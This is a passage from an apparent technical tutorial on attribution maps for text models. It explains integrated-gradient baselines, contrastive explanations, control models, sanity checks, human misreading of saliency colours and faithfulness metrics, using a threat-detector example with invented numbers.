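Bastings and colleagues also compared settings within each method, such as whether to explain the logit or the probability. This choice made little difference for most of the gradient methods, but it did matter for integrated gradients. In a model with two classes, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). At a logit of 6, p is 0.9975 and the factor is about 0.0025. Every word's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the words doesn't change. Integrated gradients takes gradients at many points between the baseline and the text, and the factor is different at each. The factor reaches its maximum of 0.25 where the model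 is undecided. Explaining the probability therefore gives extra weight to the words that matter around that point, which can change the ranking.

### Choosing which output to explain

A threat detector has few possible outputs, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and explaining why it chose one token over all the others is often uninformative. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, since "from" rules out nearly every word that doesn't end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "barking" rather than another verb.

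Their remedy is to explain the difference between the output for the target token and the output for a foil, an alternative that the model could have chosen:

score of word i = (gradient of [F(target) − F(foil)] at word i) · xᵢ

For gradient times input and word removal, this equals the score for the target minus the score for the foil. The gradient norm has no such shortcut, because the norm of a difference is not the difference of the norms. Invented numbers show the effect on the map:

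| Word | "barking" alone | "barking" against "crying" | "barking" against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4 |
| dog | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 | 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 |
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 − 3.9 = 0.1 | 4.0 − 4.0 = 0 |

In the real maps, "dog" likewise favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", which people have less reason to stop. The three maps explain different choices by the same model at the same moment, and none of them is wrong.

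To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason for choosing "themselves" over "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive maps picked out the deciding word better than ordinary maps did, especially when it was far from the prediction. Ordinary maps sometimes did no better than random scores. This test mostly measures plausibility, because Yin and Neubig decided in advance which word ought to matter. But they also had people guess which of two words GPT-2 would write, and contrastive maps improved the guesses, which a map that merely looks right is less likely to do.

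The choice of foil affects what a map can show about concepts. If a moderator asks a chatbot whether a message is a threat and it answers "Yes", a map for "Yes" alone may highlight the instruction to answer yes or no, because that instruction makes "Yes" likelier than thousands of unrelated tokens. Explaining "Yes" against "No" removes most of this effect. The contrast is sharper if the chatbot has to choose between the labels "threat" and "joke". People use "kill" in both, so a model that separates them well should depend less on "kill" and more on whatever distinguishes the two. The foil is also another setting that a person could adjust until the map highlights the expected words, so it is best to fix it before looking at any map.

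Often the thing to explain is a whole answer. The usual target is then its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token in this way:

score = log [P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown)]

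If the answer has a probability of 0.02 with the full prompt and 0.005 when the token is unknown, the token's score is log 4, or about 1.39. The second probability is the average of the answer's probabilities with each token of the vocabulary in the gap, weighted by how well that token fits the rest of the prompt. This removes the fixed baseline, but the score now compares the token with its likely substitutes. If "kill" is a likely substitute for "hurt" in a message, the chatbot would often have called the message a threat anyway, so "hurt" gets a low score. A reader could mistake that for evidence that violent words don't matter.

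Many systems instead compute one map per token of the answer and add the maps up. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this misses any influence that passes through the model's own earlier text. For example, a chatbot might write "the sender knows where the child is" and then conclude "threat". In this example, "threat" gets 20% of its influence directly from the word "school" in the message and 80% from the chatbot's own sentence, which in turn gets 90% of its influence from "school". The direct share alone makes "school" look unimportant, but including the indirect route raises its share to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

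Walker and Ewetz track these routes with a graph that links each token to the ones that influenced it. On four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved scores on faithfulness tests by up to 40% on average. To keep the calculation stable, they set negative influences to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each token add to 1. A phrase like "just kidding" that only makes the verdict "threat" less likely would be missing from such a graph.

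Attribution maps are also harder to interpret for long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in unrelated text and asked the model Llama-2-7B to repeat it. They measured what share of each map's total score fell on the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. Even in short prompts, every method they examined gave more than half of the total score to the unrelated text, much of it to punctuation and words like "the". In prompts of 10,000 tokens, that share could exceed 90%. The test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence, which may be too strict, since a long distraction could lower the model's confidence in the password. Even so, the total score of a group of words in a long document can be misleading, because thousands of tiny scores add up.

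### Compared with what?

A baseline is the reference input that the message is compared with, and the choice of baseline can determine the whole map, even for a very small model. Suppose the model is f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ stands for "hurt" and x₂ for "you". The output is 1 if the message contains both words and 0 otherwise. The message to explain contains both, so the input is (1, 1).

With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "hurt" is x₂, which averages 0.5 along the way. Multiplying that average by the input's distance from its baseline, which is 1, gives "hurt" a score of 0.5, and "you" gets the same. With the baseline (0, 1), "you" is present from the start, so the gradient for "hurt" is always 1 and "hurt" scores 1. "You" scores 0 because its distance from the baseline is 0. The baseline (1, 0) reverses these two scores.

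| Baseline | Comparison message | Score of "hurt" | Score of "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | contains neither word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | contains only "you" | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | contains only "hurt" | 0 | 1 |

The scores add up to 1 in every row, as completeness requires. Checking the sum can reveal a calculation error, but not whether the baseline was sensible.

The zeros in the table arise because integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, so any word that is the same in the input and the baseline scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Suppose someone explains "I will kill you" with the natural-looking baseline "I will see you". Both pronouns score zero, although they distinguish this threat from the cry for help "They will kill me". The map would highlight only "kill" because of the baseline, whether the model relied on keywords or on who is threatening whom.

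One response is to use many baselines and average the maps. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a version called expected gradients, which draws its baselines from a reference collection, typically the training data. This makes the map less dependent on any one baseline, but more dependent on what is common in the collection. For the small model, suppose that 80% of the reference messages contain "you" without "hurt" and the other 20% contain neither. The average score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for "hurt" and 0.1 for "you". The model needs both words equally, and "hurt" scores higher only because it is rarer in the collection. These scores are a reasonable guide to what sets the message apart from ordinary ones, but a misleading guide to what the model requires.

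The model's output for the baseline also matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output rather than of a difference between two outputs. It adds that the baseline should contain no signal, because a strange input could happen to score zero, and its peculiarities would then show up in the map.

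"Near zero" means different things for different outputs. In a two-class model, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so the model is undecided, while a probability of 0 means that the model is certain of the other class. For a sentiment model, a baseline with a near-zero probability of "positive" is therefore a firmly negative text, not a neutral one. *FRInGe* mentions a proposal to define "no information" as the input that leaves the model most uncertain, which for two classes means a probability of 0.5. That suits sentiment but seems wrong for threats, because a good detector should give an empty message a threat probability near 0. Comparing a message with an empty one shows everything that raised the probability from near 0, while comparing it with a borderline one shows only what raised it above 0.5.

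### The advice on zeros, padding, masks and averages

For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends an all-zero embedding as the baseline. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a valid input, since it doesn't correspond to any word. Its justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a word's embedding would approach zero as the word lost all importance. The study of agency described earlier also used zeros.

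Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used the padding token, a filler that makes texts equally long, as the baseline. They were more worried about the straight path from the baseline to the input than about the baseline itself. A point halfway between the embeddings of padding and "good" may be far from every real word, and nobody trained the model on such inputs. They therefore used a path that stays close to real words. On a DistilBERT model, a smaller relative of BERT, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310.

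Enguehard proposed a simpler fix, using the mask token as the baseline. BERT and similar models learn by filling in masked words, so this token has replaced every kind of word during training. Enguehard argued that the padding token's embedding, by contrast, is untrained and could happen to lie close to that of a word with a definite meaning. On the same sentiment task, changing the baseline from padding to mask raised the comprehensiveness of ordinary integrated gradients on DistilBERT from 0.251 to 0.445. With the mask baseline, Sanyal and Ren's method reached only 0.384. The padding baseline had evidently done more harm than the unnatural points on the straight line.

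Enguehard's own method changes one word at a time from a mask to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so that the sentence keeps its meaning. It scored higher still, at 0.473. Enguehard notes that the scores within each word add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. That sum is the word's final score, apart from a rescaling. The method is therefore equivalent to word removal with a mask token, which gives the same number by running the model once more with the word masked, without gradients or intermediate steps. Enguehard's method took about five days for BERT on 2,000 film reviews. Like word removal, it would give both "hurt" and "kill" a zero when either word alone is enough.

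Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask and tested the near-zero rule directly. They fed a model sequences made up of nothing but mask tokens or nothing but padding:

| Tokens in the sequence | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output for padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

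Some of the outputs are above 1, so they are presumably logits, not probabilities. For a text of 100 tokens with an output of 3.0, the scores would have to add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline. The padding baseline would therefore account for 1.12, over a third of the output, and the map would not show it. For a single token, neither baseline gives an output close to zero, so the mask's advantage depends on the length of the text.

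The two papers agree on using the mask as the baseline but disagree about what is wrong with padding. Enguehard thinks the padding embedding is untrained, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training has changed it. Either could be true of a particular model, and checking what a model outputs for a proposed baseline takes only one run, so there is little reason to rely on a general theory. Sinha Roy and Kundu's method combines the mask with a new path through real words and reaches a comprehensiveness of 0.389 on DistilBERT. They compare this with 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients, a figure Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so much of the improvement may come from the baseline rather than the path.

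The average embedding is another possible baseline, listed by both Bastings and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey. It avoids favouring any single word, but like an all-zero embedding, it doesn't represent a real word. Bastings and colleagues also planted known marker words in the training data to test whether attribution methods could find them. In BERT, integrated gradients generally found the markers more reliably with a mask baseline than with a zero baseline, but still did worse than the plain gradient norm.

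Most of this evidence comes from BERT and its relatives, which have a mask token. Today's chatbots mostly use autoregressive models, which learn by predicting the next token and usually have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard recommends padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or zeros. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues argued that neither works. An autoregressive model never learns what an absent word looks like, so it has no reason to treat zeros or padding as absence. Its output then shows how it reacts to unfamiliar input, not what the missing word contributed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) similarly reports that starting integrated gradients from zeros in a large language model distorted the maps, and attributes this to the part of the path that lies outside anything the model saw in training.

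Madsen and colleagues build an alternative, so they have a stake in the argument. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text with any share of its tokens masked, up to all of them. For such a model, the mask does mean "no information at this position". *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same property. It masks the whole prompt, keeps the text generated so far, and divides the resulting change in output among the prompt's tokens.

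The argument is convincing for the two endpoints but less so for the points between them. In training, each position holds either the mask or a real token, never a blend of the two, yet Madsen and colleagues describe the points between mask and word as states that the model was trained on. Nearly all the steps in integrated gradients use such blends. Replacing a word with the mask and running the model again keeps the input close to what the model saw in training, so the case for a trained baseline is stronger for word removal than for integrated gradients. The case is also weaker for BERT than Enguehard's argument suggests, because BERT's training masks only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a sentence made up entirely of masks is also unlike its training inputs.

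An autoregressive model isn't guaranteed to respond meaningfully to zeros or padding, but this doesn't prove that every map of such a model is wrong. Whether the response is meaningful has to be tested. The safest comparisons for these models are with real text. Mapmakers can replace a word with several plausible alternatives, average over likely replacements as Shilpika and colleagues do, or delete a phrase if the sentence remains grammatical without it. None of these methods assumes a universal baseline that represents "nothing", so mapmakers have to say what they are comparing the message with.

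### What to report with a map

Readers can't see any of these choices in a coloured sentence. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, built around what counts as a missing feature, the reference, the path, the way of altering the input and any rule for passing scores back through the network. For a map that somebody offers as evidence about a concept, the following details matter most:

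- the exact output, including the foil if there is one, and whether it is a logit, a probability or a log-probability
- the method, how it turns each word's list of numbers into one score, and whether the score has a sign
- the baseline, written out, with the model's output for it and for the real text
- the number of steps or samples, and how closely the scores add up if the method promises that they should
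- any merging, hiding or rescaling of scores before display
- what happens to the top words under at least one other reasonable baseline

A caption can report this in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We used integrated gradients with 200 steps to explain the logit of 'threat' minus the logit of 'no threat'. The output is 3.1 for the message and 0.2 for the baseline, which masks every word. The scores are signed and add up to 2.85 of the expected 2.9. We merged word pieces and hid no scores. 'Hurt' ranks first with this baseline and third when the baseline is 'I will see you tonight'."

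People are most likely to leave out the last item, which is also the most informative. If "hurt" comes first under every reasonable baseline, the influence claim no longer depends on one arbitrary setting. If it comes first under only one, the caption has to include that fact, because which word is highlighted then depends on the baseline as much as on the model.

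## Comparing the map with controls and reading it without bias

A good caption lets other people reproduce a map, but someone still chose which text to show. If an analyst looks through a hundred maps of a threat detector and publishes the one on which "kill" stands out most, readers learn only that such a map exists. Stronger evidence requires comparing the concept words with other words, and the detector with models that lack the concept. The second comparison also shows how often a model without the concept produces the expected map, a rate that was invented for the earlier Bayesian example.

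### A test with word lists

An analyst can turn the impression that violent words score high into a test in five steps:

1. Write down the concept words before looking at any map, and fix the method, output and baseline at the same time.
2. Pair each concept word with a control word that has nothing to do with the concept but is the same part of speech, about as common and about as pleasant or unpleasant.
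3. For each word, draw a random sample of texts that contain it, including texts that the detector does not flag, and record the word's score in each.
4. Average the scores for each word, subtract the control word's average from the concept word's, and average these differences over all pairs.
5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

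Each kind of matching rules out another explanation for high scores. Rare words may score high because the model reacts strongly to anything unusual, and verbs may score higher than prepositions whatever the topic. For a threat detector, matching emotional tone is the most important of the three, because the detector might respond to unpleasant language in general.

In this invented example, each score is a percentage of the map's total, averaged over 50 messages of similar length. To show what matching for tone does, the analyst uses two sets of controls:

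| Concept word | Score | Neutral control | Score | Unpleasant control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hurt | 18 | climb | 2 | fail | 10 |
| kill | 22 | sing | 4 | cry | 16 |
| stab | 16 | fold | 2 | vomit | 18 |
| shoot | 14 | paint | 4 | stink | 10 |
| beat | 10 | wash | 0 | lose | 12 |
| burn | 8 | bake | 2 | rot | 14 |
| Average | 14.7 | | 2.3 | | 13.3 |

If the violent words were no different from the controls, it would not matter which word in a pair was labelled "concept" and which "control". Swapping the labels reverses the sign of that pair's difference, and six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of swaps. Against the neutral controls, the average difference is 12.3 points. Only the actual labelling gives a value that high, so the p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. Against the unpleasant controls, the average difference is 1.3 points, and 21 of the 64 combinations give a value at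 least that high, so the p-value is about 0.33.

This detector reacts to violent verbs, but the test gives no good evidence that it reacts to them more than to other unpleasant verbs. An analyst who had used only the neutral controls would have missed that. The second result doesn't prove that the two groups are equal, since a test with only six pairs can easily miss a real difference. Thirty pairs would be better, but they allow over a billion combinations, so software would try a random selection of them.

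Adding more messages can't make up for testing too few words. Five hundred messages containing "kill" give a precise average for "kill" but no information about "stab". Testing many lists also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent lists of irrelevant words, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reach a p-value below 0.05, so a report should mention every list the analyst tried.

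Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on grammar. They had language models predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and used a fixed rule to sort the preceding nouns by whether they matched the correct verb. After "the consultant that loves the parents", for example, "consultant" matches and "parents" doesn't. A map passed if a matching noun scored higher than every non-matching noun. When the model chose the wrong form, a non-matching noun had to score highest instead.

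In news text, when the model had chosen the right form, random scores would pass 54.6% of the time. Integrated gradients passed 85.6% of the time on an LSTM, an older type of network, but gradient times input passed only 48.4% of the time, which is worse than random. Without the random baseline, a reader might have taken 48.4% for a partial success.

Passing a word-list test supports the word-family claim but can't establish the concept claim, because a keyword model with large weights on violent verbs would also pass. Splitting the sample into threats and harmless messages comes closer to establishing the concept claim. In the keyword model described earlier, removing "hurt" lowers the score by 2.0 both in "I will hurt you tonight" and in "My knees hurt tonight". If a detector had learned the concept, removing the word should change the score a lot for the first message and hardly at all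 for the second.

### What each control model isolates

The same test can be run on other models. Each control lacks something that the detector has, so a difference between their maps shows what that missing part contributes:

| Control | How to make it | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Keep the architecture and replace everything the model learned with random numbers | Learning of any kind |
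| Model before fine-tuning | Take the general language model as it was before training on threats | What the threat examples added |
| Shuffled labels | Train a copy on the same texts with the labels reassigned at random | The link between texts and labels |
| Keyword model | Learn one weight per word from the same texts and labels | Anything beyond single words |
| Shuffled word order | Train a copy on the same texts with the words of each text scrambled | The use of word order |

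The model before fine-tuning is the control that requires the most care. A general language model has no threat score until someone adds a final layer, which can be random or trained. The model may also have learned much about threats from ordinary text. If its maps resemble the detector's, the detector may simply have learned the concept before fine-tuning.

A version of the word-order control that takes less compute runs the finished detector on scrambled messages. But the detector's training data contained no scrambled text, so its maps may change merely because the input is strange. Training a copy on scrambled text avoids this. That copy can't distinguish "the neighbour threatened the postman" from "the postman threatened the neighbour", so if its maps and accuracy match the detector's, there is little sign that the detector uses word order.

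*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for comparing a model with many randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the model) / (1 + number of copies)

The score can be any measure of how good an explanation looks, such as the gap between concept words and controls. Suppose the invented detector has a gap of 12.3 points over neutral words, and none of 20 copies with random weights has a gap above 4 points. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest value that 20 copies allow. But suppose a keyword model, which only adds up word weights, has a gap of 15 points after training on the same messages. The detector has clearly learned something about violent words, but the keyword model shows the same pattern more strongly.

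The keyword model is therefore the most important control for the concept claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a randomised network a low bar. The next question is whether attribution maps meet even that standard.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

The best-known check comes from image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

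With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the rank correlation between the original and new scores, with signs kept, fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input image is visible in the map whatever the network computes. Adebayo's team point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar images.

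In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The integrated gradients map of a handwritten zero still looked like a zero, and an analyst could have mistaken it for the map of a working classifier.

Whether a method passes such checks also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed there, because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Failing the check on one dataset is therefore a reason to doubt the method for that use, but it doesn't show that the method will fail on others.

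Text has no outlines to show through in a map, so results from images may not carry over. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the checks on a BERT model that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. After they randomised just the final layer, the median similarity between the new integrated gradients maps and the originals was close to zero. Maps of a model trained on shuffled labels also looked different from the originals. They argue that each word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding entries, in which positive and negative values tend to cancel, so multiplying by the input has little effect on the map.

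Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They used four pretrained models, including BERT, on four datasets and compared the top-scoring quarter of tokens on pairs of maps. Their measure divides the number of tokens in both top quarters by the number in at least one. Two random maps of a long text would overlap by about 14%. The averages were much higher:

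| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between a trained and an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the text) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 65% | 29% |

The two trained models differed only in the random initialization of their final layers, and they agreed on most predictions. The overlap between their maps therefore shows how similar we can expect two trained models' maps to be. For the first three methods, an untrained model's maps overlapped with the trained model's about as much as the second trained model's did. Only Shapley values clearly distinguished the untrained model from the second trained one.

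Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the pretrained model, so their "untrained" control had learned a lot about language but nothing about the task. It is closer to the model before fine-tuning than to a network that has learned nothing.

But Kokhlikyan and colleagues also saw the maps change when only the final layer was random, so the two studies still seem to conflict. The likely reason is that Zafar's team used the L2 norm, which has no sign, while Kokhlikyan's team kept the signs. A random final layer can reverse every word's effect, so that "wonderful" lowers the score by as much as it used to raise it. This would flip every sign in the map but leave the norms unchanged. Over many random layers, some signed maps would be reversed and others not, so their average similarity to the original would be near zero even if the same words stood out every time. Adebayo's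 team saw the same difference between signed and unsigned scores in images. A single-colour map that shows only the size of each score is therefore the kind most likely to look right for a model that has not learned the task.

Other choices can widen the gap between trained and untrained models. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used scores based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. After extra training meant to make the maps more stable, the overlap was 0.41 to 0.56 among trained models and 0.12 to 0.28 between trained and untrained ones. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. This reduced the overlap with an untrained model in 10 of 12 comparisons using Shapley-based scores, but generally did not help with integrated gradients.

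A map can be faithful even when the model is untrained. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of their attribution scores until the predicted label changed. On untrained models, this took fewer removals than removing tokens at random, for every attribution method they tried. The maps had correctly identified the tokens that drove the output, even though the output was meaningless.

Other kinds of explanation have this problem too. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar false findings about AI models. In one of its own experiments, probes predicted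 the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about which words were in the text, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with features extracted from inside a model.

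### Three psychologists and 178 texts

The agency study shows that experts can rate maps favorably while the claim that the model has learned the concept remains untested. Aghababaei and colleagues worked with an existing classifier, BERTAgent, which gives a text a positive score for agency and a negative one for its absence. They chose integrated gradients after comparing it with three other methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For the expert ratings, they used 200 texts from experiments that led people to write in a more or less agentic way. All 200 texts scored above 0.2 or below −0.2, which excluded texts the classifier scored as neutral.

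Three psychologists then reviewed the maps, which the team had already edited for readability. For each text, they rated how much of the agentic wording the map had found and how much it had marked wrongly, using "none", "some", "many" or "all". The team dropped 22 texts because the classifier seemed to have the direction of agency wrong. Only one psychologist had flagged 13 of these, two had flagged another 8, and all three had flagged one. On the remaining 178 texts, the average ratings for correct highlights were near the top of the scale, and the maps did best on short texts with strong agency.

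The psychologists agreed with one another less than these averages suggest. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Two of the psychologists, B and C, reached 0.66 on correct highlights and 0.63 on false alarms. Psychologist A agreed much less with either of them:

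| Pair | Correct highlights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| A and B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| A and C | 0.27 | 0.30 |

If trained psychologists disagree about which words express agency, their approval is an unreliable standard for judging a map. The team reasonably calls the disagreement unsurprising for such a difficult task.

Most of Aghababaei and colleagues' choices make sense for locating agentic words in a text. A map can't locate the source of positive agency in a text that the classifier has wrongly scored as negative. They also compared random words with the passages that writers and readers of 802 short appeals for a cause had highlighted as most likely to move people to act. Where the highlights were short, an equal number of random words carried only about 40% as much of the agency score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*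 (Sun, 2026) lists utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, separately from plausibility and faithfulness. The agency maps may well be useful to a social psychologist who wants to find passages likely to move people to act.

The design cannot show that BERTAgent has learned the concept of agency, and the team doesn't try to prove that it has. BERTAgent's developers generated its training examples from dictionaries of agentic words, so an obvious rival explanation is that it learned only to associate certain words with agency. A keyword model built from those dictionaries would highlight many of the same words, but the psychologists never saw maps from such a model. They also never saw some of the most informative scores. In one sentence with positive agency overall, for example, "lazy" had a negative score, which the editing set to zero. A negative score for "lazy"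 where the writer denies being lazy could mean that the classifier is reacting to the word itself. Finally, the team removed the texts on which a keyword model and a model with the concept would differ most, those where the usual words mislead and a classifier that relied on keywords would get the direction wrong.

A fairer test of the concept claim would use the same 22 texts, show the psychologists the unedited scores with their signs, and mix in maps from a keyword model without telling them which model each map came from.

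Another part of the same study shows why shuffled labels are a useful control. The team deliberately overfitted a classifier on 336 stories of verbal aggression, training it until it got every label right, and then listed the 20 highest-scoring words for each label. The list for stories in which the victim felt strong fear includes "scare", "afraid" and "violent", and the team discusses words like these as confirmation of the method. That list and the one for strong sexual objectification also include "pizza". Since networks can memorise shuffled labels too, perfect accuracy on the training stories doesn't show that a list reflects anything general about fear. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how many fitting words turn up by chance. Some probably would, because every story is about aggression.

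### How readers misjudge coloured words

Even an unedited map has to be interpreted by a reader. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 coloured sentences each, taken from reviews, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The researchers had chosen the colours at random, so a word's colour had no connection with its length or meaning. Any effect of length or meaning on the ratings therefore had to come from the readers.

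Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the maps as intended. But longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight letters, presumably because they cover a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones, and ratings rose gradually during the session. Strongly positive or negative words also seemed more important than their colour justified. Some readers said they had overruled the map. One gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter.

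The effect of emotional words is the most worrying one for the concept claim, because a reader who would have relied on "kill" may therefore judge it more important than its colour warrants. But the evidence for this effect is limited. Schuff and colleagues found it in their first study but not in a later one with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores. A German study with 25 people did not test it. Only the effects of colour and word length appeared in all three studies.

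A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed coloured sentences from Wikipedia to 100 people and confirmed the effect of word length. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important, because readers treat the two as a unit. A strongly coloured word that was not part of the same phrase made its neighbour seem less important. When the colours came from Shapley values, the pattern changed, and the word on the right had more influence within a phrase. No simple rule can yet correct for the effect of neighbours, and Jacovi and colleagues question whether maps should go on scoring single words at all.

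People misread other kinds of explanation in a similar way. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) found that the actual dependencies between steps in a model's written reasoning differ substantially from those readers expect.

Some remedies are simple. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured text with a bar chart, the influence of word length disappeared, since a bar's height does not depend on the number of letters in the word. Adjusting the colours to offset predicted misreadings reduced the drift over the session. A plain list of words and signed scores should also help, and it lets readers check small differences they can't judge by shade.

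Even with these remedies, a reader may find a map convincing because it highlights the expected words. A blind comparison can test whether readers can tell the detector's maps from those of a keyword model, which is just a list of weighted words. An analyst prepares 20 pairs of maps. Each pair shows the same message as scored by the detector and by the keyword model, in random order and with the same colour scale. Readers then say which map in each pair comes from the detector. Someone who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If readers who know the subject well do no better than guessing, the keyword model's maps would have convinced them just as much as the detector's.

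## Testing whether the map is faithful to the model

A detector's maps may be accurate even if readers can't tell them from a keyword model's, because the detector may work much like a keyword model. Faithfulness tests check a map's accuracy by treating it as a set of predictions. If the map gives "hurt" a high attribution, removing that word from the message should lower the threat score a lot, while removing a word with an attribution near zero should change the score little.

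### Removing words and keeping words

Jay DeYoung and colleagues made two measures standard in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the k words with the highest scores go:

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without its k top-scored words)

Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only those words stay:

sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the k top-scored words)

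A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. In the keyword model, "I will hurt you tonight" scores 3.1, and "hurt" has the highest attribution. Removing "hurt" lowers the score to 1.1, so comprehensiveness is the drop of 2.0. Keeping only "hurt" lowers the score to 2.0, so sufficiency is the drop of 1.1.

Any single k is arbitrary, so researchers average over several. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of models with some attention layers removed, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, uses 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, rounds up to whole words and drops duplicates. In a five-word message, that leaves k = 1 and k = 3. The keyword model's comprehensiveness is 2.0 for one word and 2.8 for three, an average of 2.4. Its sufficiency is 1.1 for one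 word and 0.3 for three, an average of 0.7.

A deletion curve avoids the choice of k by removing every word in turn, starting with the highest score:

| Words removed so far | none | hurt | and tonight | and you | and will | and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat logit | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The area under the curve summarises it in one number. With n words and Fₖ as the output after k removals, the formula is

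area = (1/n) × sum over k from 1 to n of (Fₖ₋₁ + Fₖ)/2

Here the area is 0.73. Removing the words in the opposite order gives 2.37, and random orders average 1.55. A small area means the output collapsed early, as it should if the top words matter most. Walker and Ewetz run the same test on current language models with whole sentences of the prompt, replacing them one after another with end-of-sequence tokens and tracking the probability of the answer.

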